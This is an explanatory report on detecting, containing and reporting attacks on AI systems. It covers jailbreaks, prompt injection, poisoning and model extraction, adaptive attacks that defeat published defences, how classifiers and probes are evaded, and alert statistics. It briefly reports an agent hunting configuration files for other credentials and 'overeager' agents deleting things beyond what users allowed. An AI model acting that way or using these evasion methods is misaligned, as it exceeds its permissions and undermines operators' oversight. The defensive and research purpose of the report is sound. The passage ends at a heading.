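# Detecting, containing and reporting successful attacks on AI systems

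## What a successful attack on an AI system is, and what follows it

An attack on an AI system succeeds when the attacker makes the system do something its operator does not allow, or obtains something the operator meant to protect. An attacker can target any part of the system, including the model (the trained network that turns an input into an output), the tools the model can use (such as a web browser or a payment service), the memory it keeps between sessions, the data sources it draws on, the accounts it acts through and the computers it runs on.

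Some attacks get through developers' defences. Somebody then has to notice the attack, stop the damage, repair the system and tell the people concerned. Security staff call this work incident response, and it is much older than today's AI systems. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidance on it back to 1991.

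### The main kinds of attack

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes an input that gets the model to do something its developer has forbidden. For example, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison when asked directly might explain it when the user presents the request as a scene from a novel.

In a prompt injection the user is usually a victim. The attacker hides instructions in content that the model will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise an inbox in which one email contains a line telling the assistant to forward recent invoices to an outside address. The injection succeeds if the assistant forwards them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry guide, calls this "indirect" prompt injection and uses "prompt injection" alone for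 manipulative messages typed straight into the chat, which are hard to tell apart from jailbreaking.

Poisoning means planting material in what a model learns from or remembers. The Coalition's example is a batch of fake reviews added to a training dataset so that the model favours certain products. An attacker can also poison an assistant's memory, for example by getting it to store a false note that a supplier has changed its bank account, so that weeks later the assistant pays the wrong people. NIST (2025), in a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, judges poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases it lists involve systems that kept learning after release. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, updated itself from conversations with users, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day. An assistant that saves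 notes from whatever it reads can be poisoned in a similar way by outsiders without access to training.

An attacker can also copy a model through its answers, which is called model extraction. A company might buy access to a competitor's translation model, submit a very large number of sentences and train its own model on the translations. Research cited by NIST shows that this method can't produce an exact copy, and that even guaranteeing identical behaviour would take an impractical amount of computation. The attacker instead gets a different model that does the job about as well. To get the original, an attacker has to steal its weights, the files of numbers that training produced.

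A successful attack on an AI system can be an ordinary intrusion into the computers and accounts around the model. For example, an attacker might use a stolen password to open the cloud account where a company keeps its model's weights or its users' conversations. This counts as an attack on the AI system even if nobody has sent the model any input.

### Vulnerability, attempt, near miss and incident

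A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use. A researcher who finds a working jailbreak on a test account and tells the developer has found a vulnerability. An attempt is when somebody tries to use a vulnerability. An incident is an event in which an attack succeeded or harm occurred.

Official definitions of "incident" are broader. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current guidance, takes its definition from a 2014 US federal law, which covers any occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or an information system without lawful authority. An attack can therefore count as an incident before it has achieved anything. The guidance also distinguishes incidents from plain events, such as a login attempt, and from adverse events, which have or could have bad consequences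 and which somebody must analyse before declaring an incident. Two companies that experience the same events in a month can thus publish very different incident counts.

Near misses were given an official definition only recently, and for a related problem. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, covers control incidents, in which an AI agent, a system that carries out actions by itself, breaks its operator's limits without instruction from anyone. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the term US agencies now use where they wrote "AI" earlier in the year.) It defines a near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. The agencies exclude prompt injection because they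 consider an agent that obeys an attacker's text to be acting on instructions. The idea can easily be applied to attacks, however. If the email assistant obeys the hidden line and writes the message, but a rule against mailing unknown addresses then blocks it, the model has failed but the system has still stopped the attack.

What counts as success depends on the attack.

| Attack | Failed attempt | Success |
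|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The model refuses, or a filter stops the answer | The user gets the forbidden content, or the model carries out the forbidden task |
| Prompt injection | The model ignores the hidden instruction, or another control blocks the action | The system does what the attacker's text told it to do |
| Poisoning | The developer removes the planted material, or it has no effect | The system later behaves as the attacker planned |
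| Copying through answers | The provider cuts off access before the attacker has enough answers | The copy does the task about as well as the original |
| Ordinary intrusion | The stolen password no longer works | The attacker gets into an account, a machine or stored data |

Defenders cannot always see the effects listed in the right-hand column. A copied model runs on the attacker's computers, where they cannot watch it. Poisoned data may go unused for months. A jailbroken model may confidently give a recipe that would not work, so someone with the relevant knowledge has to read the answer before anyone can call the attack a success.

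Jailbreaks are also hard to classify. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, propose two categories for NIST's future work: incidents in which the AI is under attack, such as prompt injection, model theft and poisoning, and incidents in which the use or failure of an AI system causes harm, such as a model helping a criminal. A successful jailbreak has features of both. It may expose no data and interrupt no service, and any damage may come from what the user does with the answer. Some researchers define incidents by their effects, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) does, and under such a definition the forbidden answer alone may not qualify. These choices matter in practice. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested eight criteria for escalating AI incidents on ten cases and found that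 the criteria depend on definitions settled beforehand.

### The stages of incident response

Security teams commonly describe their work as a sequence: preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication (removing the cause), recovery, and lessons learned. The sequence comes from the 2012 edition of NIST's guide, Special Publication 800-61. Nelson and colleagues replaced that edition with Revision 3 in April 2025. Revision 3 is still in force, as NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2 November 2026) lists an update of the guide as future work.

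Revision 3 keeps the tasks but rearranges them under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect make up preparation. Detect covers finding and analysing possible attacks, Respond covers containing them and removing the cause, and Recover covers restoring what the incident damaged. Revision 3 also no longer leaves lessons learned until the end. Nelson and colleagues explain that when the old cycle was drawn up, incidents were fairly rare and teams usually finished with them in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so lessons held until afterwards would reach some people too late to be useful.

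The email assistant shows what each stage involves. Before any incident, its operator lists what the assistant can reach, decides who may switch it off and makes sure it keeps records. Then a customer complains about a strange message, or a detector (any rule, classifier, model or person that flags suspicious activity) picks out a run of emails to an unfamiliar address. Analysts establish that the assistant sent them, work out why, and search for other inboxes with the same hidden text. Nelson and colleagues warn against a superficial search, since the incident can then continue unnoticed on other targets.

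Containment keeps the incident from growing. The operator withdraws the assistant's permission to send mail, which stops the invoices from leaving even though the hostile email is still there. To remove the cause, the operator deletes that email and anything the assistant copied from it into memory, and closes the path that let a stranger's text trigger an outgoing message. During recovery, the operator restores the sending function, checks that it works and monitors it. Staff then write an after-action report on the incident, the response and the lessons.

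Teams do not always move through this process as fast as they can. Nelson and colleagues describe a trade-off between restoring service quickly and leaving the attacker in place long enough to learn more. They consider the delay dangerous because the attacker may use the time to reach other systems. NIST, NSA and CISA divide the work for AI agents a little differently, into Prepare, Detect, Respond, Recover and Report, and the separate stage for reporting makes it harder to neglect.

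### What is different when the system is a model

None of the assumptions behind ordinary incident response holds reliably for a language model. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* lists them: the same input gives the same output, a defect corresponds to a line of code, and replaying the failure shows whether the patch worked.

A language model normally picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so a malicious prompt can work in one session and fail in the next. If a prompt works one time in twenty and each try is independent, an investigator who runs it twenty times has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing it fail every time, and might wrongly conclude that the reported attack never happened or that the repair has succeeded. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *When the Playbook Breaks*, therefore advise investigators to reconstruct events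 from the logs rather than rely on reproducing them. Microsoft recommends monitoring the system for a period after every repair, because one clean test is weak evidence that the repair worked.

Attacks on AI systems can be hard to spot in logs. An intruder in a computer network tends to leave malware, odd logins or altered files. When someone talks a customer-service chatbot into revealing another customer's details, the evidence is a conversation, which Meghnagi and colleagues point out looks in network logs like any other request that the server answered successfully. The attacker has not broken into anything and may, in the words of the Coalition for Secure AI (2025), "simply ask your AI chatbot the right questions". Because the evidence is in the meaning of the text, only an operator who has kept the text can look for it. Meghnagi and colleagues also want investigators to ask both what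 the attacker visibly did and what the compromised session could have reached, including documents, tools and other systems that relied on its output.

Repairing an AI system after an attack can be difficult because its processing is opaque, which the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) identifies as one of the features that set AI systems apart. A harmful answer can arise from a combination of training data, later fine-tuning, a retrieved document and the user's own wording, and Microsoft accepts that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating a single defect. The operator can rewrite the model's standing instructions, add filters, remove permissions, train the model further or move to a newer version. Any of these changes may affect behaviour elsewhere, so Meghnagi and colleagues propose rerunning a fixed set of attacks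 and ordinary tasks after each one.

These difficulties are easy to overstate. Ordinary software also has intermittent faults, and a stolen cloud password calls for the same response whether the account holds model weights or payroll records. Even a prompt injection may have a conventional remedy. Nobody knows how to make a model ignore every hostile sentence, but an operator can stop the email assistant from writing to strangers, and ordinary code can enforce that rule. The difficulties are greatest for jailbreaks and poisoning, where the fault lies in the model's own behaviour. Microsoft finds that the principles of clear ownership and of containing an incident before investigating it carry over unchanged, and Meghnagi and colleagues would extend existing procedures rather than replace them. Raunak and Cihon asked their workshop, as an open question, whether the resulting incidents are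 any different from conventional ones. Few organisations have updated their response plans for AI, according to Hengesbaugh (2026) in *Thought for the week*, a lawyer's column.

### Who needs to hear about it

Users need to know whether the attack affected their data or caused actions in their name, and what to do about it. The owner of the inbox, for example, needs to know which invoices leaked and when, and whether the assistant is safe to use again.

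An attack may affect third parties who have never used the system. The invoices might contain a supplier's bank details, or an attacker might have used the assistant's accounts to get into another company's server. These third parties need dates, addresses and technical traces precise enough for them to search their own records. Sometimes an outsider notices the attack, and Nelson and colleagues advise every organisation to have a channel for such reports and to take them seriously.

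Other developers want to know the attack technique and the signs it leaves, so they can check whether it works on their own systems. Regulators need a formal account of what happened, how serious it was and what the company did. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its slides for a NIST workshop. Developers, researchers and governments share information with one another continuously, for learning and prevention. Reporting goes one way, to an authority, after a qualifying incident and within a set time. The Forum warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties, because companies would then have a reason to share less.

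To judge whether to keep relying on the system, the public needs to know what went wrong, how far it spread, and, as Nelson and colleagues recommend for public updates, what the organisation is doing to recover and prevent a repeat. A developer may well need the working attack to test its own defences, but the public does not, and publishing it could help attackers. One incident can therefore require several reports with different levels of detail.

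## What detection and containment add to prevention

Developers try to prevent attacks by training models to refuse them, filtering inputs and outputs, and restricting what an assistant may do. They usually measure how well this works by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Even if that rate is only 1%, an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. Detection and containment limit how many tries the attacker gets and how much damage a successful attack does.

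### How a low failure rate adds up

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k of them fail. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) works through the case of p = 1%. The chance of at least one success is about 60% within 90 attempts and 98% within 400, although the model is no weaker on the last attempt than on the first. Halving p buys little, since the attacker can cancel the gain by trying about twice as often.

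*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in March and April 2025 in which almost 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 leading models. They tried, for example, to make the agents leak medical records or carry out forbidden transactions. Just over 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, but participants still got every model to perform every target behaviour repeatedly.

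But real attempts are not independent. Gray Swan, the security firm that hosted the competition, built a benchmark from the successful attacks and later ran it on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula gives about 38% for ten attempts, which is close, and 99% for a hundred, which is far too high.

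The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. A failed attack is evidence that the target is hard, so the next attempt on it will probably fail too. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports this pattern for 159 harmful requests. Each request alone follows the formula, but the average over all of them rises more slowly.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn the idea into a forecasting method. They assume that each request has its own chance of success and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. The share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, much more slowly than the formula implies. Using 100 attempts per request, their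 method predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

Even this curve does not fit the Gray Swan figures. Fitted to the results for one and ten attempts, it predicts that about 85% of targets fall within a hundred, which is too high. The figures fit better with the cruder assumption that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success against 63% of targets and no chance against the other 37%.

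| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured on Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |
| Every target equally hard | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |
| Difficulty follows a Beta distribution | 4.7% | 34% | 85% |
| 63% of targets fall at 7.5% per attempt, the rest never | 4.7% | 34% | 63% |

Three measurements are too few to prove that the targets divide so neatly, but *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found a similar pattern in its own jailbreak tests. Some requests succeeded on nearly every try and many never succeeded in 100 tries, so the researchers had to add to the Beta model a separate group of requests with zero chance of success.

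This is only partly reassuring. If an operator's assistant performs one of the weaker tasks, each attack has a 7.5% chance of success, which is worse than the published 4.7%, and at least one attack in a hundred is almost certain to succeed. Where attacks never succeeded, the result covers only the attacks in the test. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, its published safety report on the model, Gray Swan used existing attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic expects determined attackers to do better if they have time to work on specific weaknesses.

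Attackers who learn from their failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested an automated attacker on agents that handle customer records. The attacker revised its approach after each round and succeeded about 37% of the time in the first round and over 85% within three rounds, compared with the 75% expected from three independent attempts. Much of the benefit of learning may come early. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, found that nearly all successful jailbreaks in its tests came from attackers that reworked their prompts after a refusal, usually within one or two revisions.

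AI4I also points out that a small success rate becomes a steady stream of harmful answers in a service with millions of interactions a day, though the rate applies only to attacks, which are an unknown fraction of those interactions. Models have also improved. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that on a newer Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in only 0.2% of single attempts, but ten times as often (2.0%) within 15 attempts.

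### Defences against attackers who adapt

Published attack success rates can also be low because the test was easy. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks. Attackers that adapted to each defence, some automated and some human, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

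There were four kinds of defence. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add wording to the model's input to keep it on the user's task or away from harmful answers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters that flag suspicious text. Data Sentinel and MELON run an extra check that the attacker supposedly does not know about.

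Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences with prompt injections on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. The table gives their results for the seven that can protect Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for the model without any defence.

| Defence | One standard attack | Automated adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
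| Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% |

Adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against the MetaSecAlign model from a reported 2% to 96%. On other tests, they succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it every time.

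Some of the gap between the two columns exists because the adaptive attacker could query the system up to 800 times per scenario, though it rarely needed that many. Across the models and defences tested on AgentDojo, the median number of queries before a first success ranged from 13 to 110, excluding scenarios in which the attacker never succeeded. A model that resists every attack in a fixed test can still be vulnerable to an adaptive attacker. With no added defence, the standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, but the adaptive attacker succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

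Human attackers did better still. Nasr and colleagues held a competition in which more than 500 participants collectively broke all 29 scenarios that the automated attacker had also tried, compared with 69% for the automated attacker. Individual submissions seldom worked, for instance 0.4% of those against MELON on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but participants made a great many.

These results mean that an operator should plan for some attacks to succeed, though prevention is still useful. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. PIGuard reduced the attack success rate, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with the filter, compared with 74% without it.

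### How much a successful attack costs

A simple model shows what can be gained after prevention has failed:

expected loss = s × h × T

The expected loss from an attack over some period is s × h × T, where s is the chance that the attack succeeds, h is the harm it does per hour, and T is the number of hours the defender takes to detect and contain it. Prevention lowers s, limits on what the system can do lower h, and detection and containment lower T. Halving any one of the three halves the expected loss, so the operator should work on whichever is cheapest to reduce.

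Suppose a company's email assistant has a 10% chance of being compromised by a prompt injection this year, and would then forward 20 confidential invoices an hour to the attacker. The company learns of the attack from customer complaints, which take three days to arrive. The expected loss is 0.10 × 20 × 72 = 144 invoices. Better training that halves the chance of success reduces this to 72. An alert on email to unfamiliar addresses, with someone on duty to switch the assistant off within two hours, reduces it to 4. Prevention alone would have to cut the chance of success from 10% to about 0.3% to do as well, and an attacker could undo much of that reduction by trying more often.

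The advantage depends on harm building up over time and on responding before the attack is finished. If the inbox held only 200 invoices, the attacker would have them all after ten hours, and cutting the response time from three days to one would not protect any of them. False alerts also take up staff time, so the gain depends on the detector's error rates too.

Now suppose the assistant can pay bills, and a hidden instruction gets it to send $50,000 to the attacker in one irreversible transfer. The company loses the same amount whether it notices after a minute or a week. Only limits set in advance can help, such as a ceiling on payments or a rule that a person must approve any new payee. With a ceiling of $1,000 a day, the attacker needs 50 days to take the same sum, and a company that notices after two days loses about $2,000. The limit makes the loss gradual, so detection can cut it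 short. Some harms cannot be capped this way. Nobody can take back a model's weights or a dangerous recipe once an attacker has copied them, whereas a stolen password can be replaced.

Detection can also stop an attack before it succeeds, because failed attempts leave traces. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt is practically certain to succeed given unlimited independent attempts. If the operator detects 5% of the failures and closes the account each time, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being shut out is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%. A weak detector can therefore greatly reduce the chance of success for an attacker who needs many attempts.

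This works only if the attacker cannot open another account. It works less well against prompt injection, since an attacker can practise on a private copy of the assistant and plant only the finished text. Anthropic notes that one such text on a public web page can affect any agent that reads it. The first detection is then valuable mainly because the provider can use it to protect everyone else.

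### Layers that fail together

How much an extra layer of defence helps depends on how often it fails on the same attacks as the other layers. The common argument for adding layers is that an attack must get past all of them. Suppose 10% of attacks succeed against a model and a filter misses 10% of attacks. If the two fail independently, only 1% of attacks should get past both. If the filter misses exactly the attacks that succeed against the model, it adds nothing, and 10% still get through. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two kinds of failure, 5.5% get through.

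When both layers are language models, their failures are likely to overlap, because the models may have learned from much the same text or one may be a smaller version of the other. Zou and colleagues found that attacks devised for one model often worked on others, and that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. An adaptive attacker also looks for the rare text that gets past both layers, so the average failure rates no longer apply. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined.

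Anthropic's own tests of additional safeguards had mixed results. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 operated a computer with extended thinking on, the safeguards lowered the success rate of a single attack attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%. For an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts, the success rate was 85.7% without the safeguards and 92.9% with them. The increase is probably noise, since it is the difference between 12 and 13 of 14 scenarios, but the safeguards clearly did not solve the problem. They helped more on Claude Opus 4.6, where VentureBeat reports that they reduced the rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Extra layers can therefore be worth having, even if they provide far less protection than one would expect from multiplying their failure rates.

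The usual reply to the objection is to combine different kinds of control. Microsoft does this, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Alongside Spotlighting and model-based filters, it has developed FIDES, which uses information-flow control. Such software labels each piece of data by where it came from and who may see it, and ordinary code blocks any action that would break a rule about those labels. If a hidden instruction got the model to try to email the invoices to a stranger, the code would still block the email because the invoices are not labeled as public.

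Nasr and colleagues did not test a related group of defences, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside material, because most of their attacks were bound to fail against them. They caution that these designs suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. An assistant cannot plan every step in advance if its job is to read a customer's email and do what the customer asks.

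Controls that look different may still share a weakness. A human approver who sees only the agent's explanation of a payment can be misled along with the agent. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) mentions misleading explanations as one way approval can fail. Separate monitoring software is little help if it runs under an account the attacker has taken over. The approver needs to see the actual payee and amount, and the monitor needs its own account and its own copy of the records.

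### What researchers have studied so far

Research has concentrated on preventing attacks. Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed 98 sources published up to July 2026 on attacks against AI agents and counted 452 safeguards in them.

| Type of safeguard | Purpose | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Keep hostile material out or stop the agent from using it | 247 |
| Detective | Identify suspicious content or behaviour | 141 |
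| Containment | Limit the damage of a successful attack | 48 |
| Corrective | Remove or repair what the attack changed | 14 |
| Recovery | Support the response afterwards, for example by revoking access and notifying others | 2 |

The review also lists 660 pairs in which a source explicitly linked a safeguard to an attack. For 382 of these pairs, nobody had evaluated the safeguard against that attack. Truong-Le and colleagues rated the protection strong in only 32 of the other 278, partial in 107 and limited in 139.

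The counts are uncertain because the two people who classified the safeguards independently agreed on the type in 69% of the cases they could compare, before settling their differences. The counts also describe what researchers write about, which may differ from what companies do. Replacing passwords and restoring backups are routine security work, so researchers may see no reason to present them as safeguards for AI. Still, corrective and recovery measures together make up less than 4% of the total, and doubling their number would raise that to only 7%.

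There are few tested methods for cleaning up after an attack, and this shortage matters most when the attack's effects remain after its source is removed. For example, deleting a malicious plug-in does not undo what it wrote into an agent's memory or passed on to other agents.

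## How attacks on AI systems are detected

Detection begins with logging, because detectors can only examine what the system makes available to them. They check the system's activity as it happens or afterwards, and raise an alert when something looks like an attack. A person or a program then has to decide whether the alert is genuine, which is difficult because most alerts are false.

### What to log

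Microsoft describes an attack that is hard to reconstruct without the full prompt. A finance analyst asks an AI tool to summarise an article on a trusted news site. An attacker has hidden an instruction in a part of the link that browsers never send to the website, so the site's logs look normal. The tool copies the whole link into its prompt, and the hidden instruction slants the summary. The analyst has done nothing unsafe, and an investigator with only the article and the summary would struggle to explain the result.

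Different attacks leave evidence in different records.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Jailbreak attempts, and any forbidden content the user obtained |
| Retrieved content, such as web pages, emails and files | The hidden text behind a prompt injection, and which other sessions read it |
| Tool calls with their exact details | What the system did, for example whom it paid or which file it deleted |
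| Memory changes | When a false note entered the memory, and from which source |
| Account activity | Stolen passwords, and groups of accounts that one customer controls |
| Network activity | Data going to an unfamiliar address, or connections from unexpected places |

Analysts can rarely detect an attack from a single record. If a hidden instruction gets an email assistant to forward an invoice, for example, the tool log shows an ordinary email. The analyst also needs the user's request, which asked only for a summary, and the hostile message the assistant read just before it sent the invoice. Analysts can easily connect these records if each includes the time and a shared session number. Microsoft advises security teams to link AI activity to the web addresses, files and user identities involved.

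Complete logs create a privacy problem because they contain the invoices and medical questions that the operator is trying to protect. Some customers want their provider to store nothing. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an Anthropic system for businesses that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Such monitoring can catch an attack in progress, but a provider that keeps no conversations cannot search them later for attacks that the monitor missed.

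### Kinds of detector

The most familiar jailbreak detectors are classifiers, models trained to label text as harmful or harmless. An input classifier checks the user's message, and an output classifier checks the answer while the model is producing it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one of each, both trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

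Attackers can exploit a system that uses separate classifiers to check the question and the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers got past the input classifier by scattering a forbidden request through harmless text, and past the output classifier by having the model answer in innocent-sounding terms. They replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question.

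A probe uses the model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes at each layer as it processes text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are values learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token. They trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens to keep one odd word from triggering an alert.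 A probe needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model over the internet usually depends on the provider to run one.

Another kind of detector checks what an agent is about to do. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user to approve each command, but in "auto mode" a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. Instructions hidden in a web page therefore never reach the classifier, and a compromised agent cannot persuade it to approve a command. The drawback is that the classifier lacks context. For example, if the agent wants to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job number in a query or made it up. Anthropic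 also runs a probe over incoming material, which adds a warning for the agent when the text looks like a prompt injection.

Some attacks become visible only when a provider compares many accounts. A single request may look ordinary even though thousands of accounts are sending near-copies of it.

Defenders can also plant a decoy password or access key, which opens nothing valuable, where an intruder would look for one, such as in a configuration file. Legitimate work never requires the decoy, so almost any use of it is suspicious. Decoys catch only intruders who look for credentials, so they don't help against someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get harmful instructions. An AI agent might also use a decoy without any attacker involved. Anthropic describes an agent that met a login error and began searching configuration files for other keys. An operator would probably want an alert about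 that too.

### Cheap screening before a costly check

Running a capable classifier on every conversation takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute needed by checking each exchange with a probe first. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

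A trial run alongside the live service tested this two-stage system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The first-stage probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one only triggers another check.

The paper compares four designs. In its tests, paid attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A serious breach is an attack that worked on more than five of the eight.

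| Design | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Serious breaches found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Part of the saving comes from newer models and more efficient software. Updating the larger classifier alone cut its compute use to a third.

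The improvement in refusal rate is smaller than in the paper's headline comparison, which uses the 0.38% published for the original 2025 system. Compared with the table's version of the older design, the rate fell only from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two middle designs refused less often. Still, even if every refusal was a mistake, the system wrongly refused only about one harmless exchange in 2,000.

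The number of attacks the system misses is harder to estimate. The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one serious breach. At the oldest design's rate, they would have been expected to find about four, with a 12% chance of finding one or none, so the contest is only modest evidence of an improvement. No attack produced answers to all eight questions in the required detail. The same was true in the contest for the design with two classifiers in sequence, but experts working outside that contest found such attacks using automated tools and considerable effort.

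There is better evidence for combining a probe with a classifier. Their errors overlap less than those of two classifiers. On about 7,000 stored attack conversations, the scores of the probe and an external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers. Together, the probe and classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

### Why most alerts are false

A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of real attacks that it misses. Neither shows how likely an alert is to be real. That depends also on the base rate, the share of all events that are attacks. By Bayes' theorem,

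P(attack | alert) = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

where p is the base rate, m the false negative rate and f the false positive rate. When attacks are very rare, even a small f produces far more false alerts than real ones.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson examined how the rarity of intrusions affects detection on ordinary computer networks. He imagined an office with a few dozen users and a million log records a day, 20 of which came from two intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and flagged one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alerts would be real. To make two thirds of them real, it could flag only one harmless record in 100,000. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, but research on power stations and paper mills led him to expect that most people would stop trusting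 a detector by the time half its alerts were false.

When attacks are rare, Claude Code's auto mode can block far more harmless actions than attacks. A quick yes-or-no check errs towards blocking, and a slower check with written reasoning reviews whatever the first one flags. Anthropic found that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones. If agents took a million actions, 100 of which were attacks, auto mode would block about 4,000 harmless actions and 83 attacks at those rates.

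| | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 93 | about 85,000 | 0.1% |
| Both stages | 83 | about 4,000 | 2% |

The second stage removes about 81,000 false alarms but misses ten attacks. Of the remaining alerts, 49 out of 50 are still false. Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of real alerts to only 2.4%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, a fiftieth of its current level.

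How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alert. At five minutes each, an analyst would need 340 hours to review the 4,083 alerts, or about four hours for every attack caught. Auto mode avoids most of this work by returning a refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. The user has to step in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm does much more harm if it suspends a customer's account or wakes an engineer at night.

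The 17% used in the calculation is also imprecise. With nine misses in 52 cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so the classifier might catch anywhere from 70 to 91 of the 100 attacks. The 52 cases were also "overeager" actions rather than attacks, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what its user had allowed, for example by deleting something in its way. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside, the classifier missed 5.7%.

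### Why one test found 17% missed and another 81%

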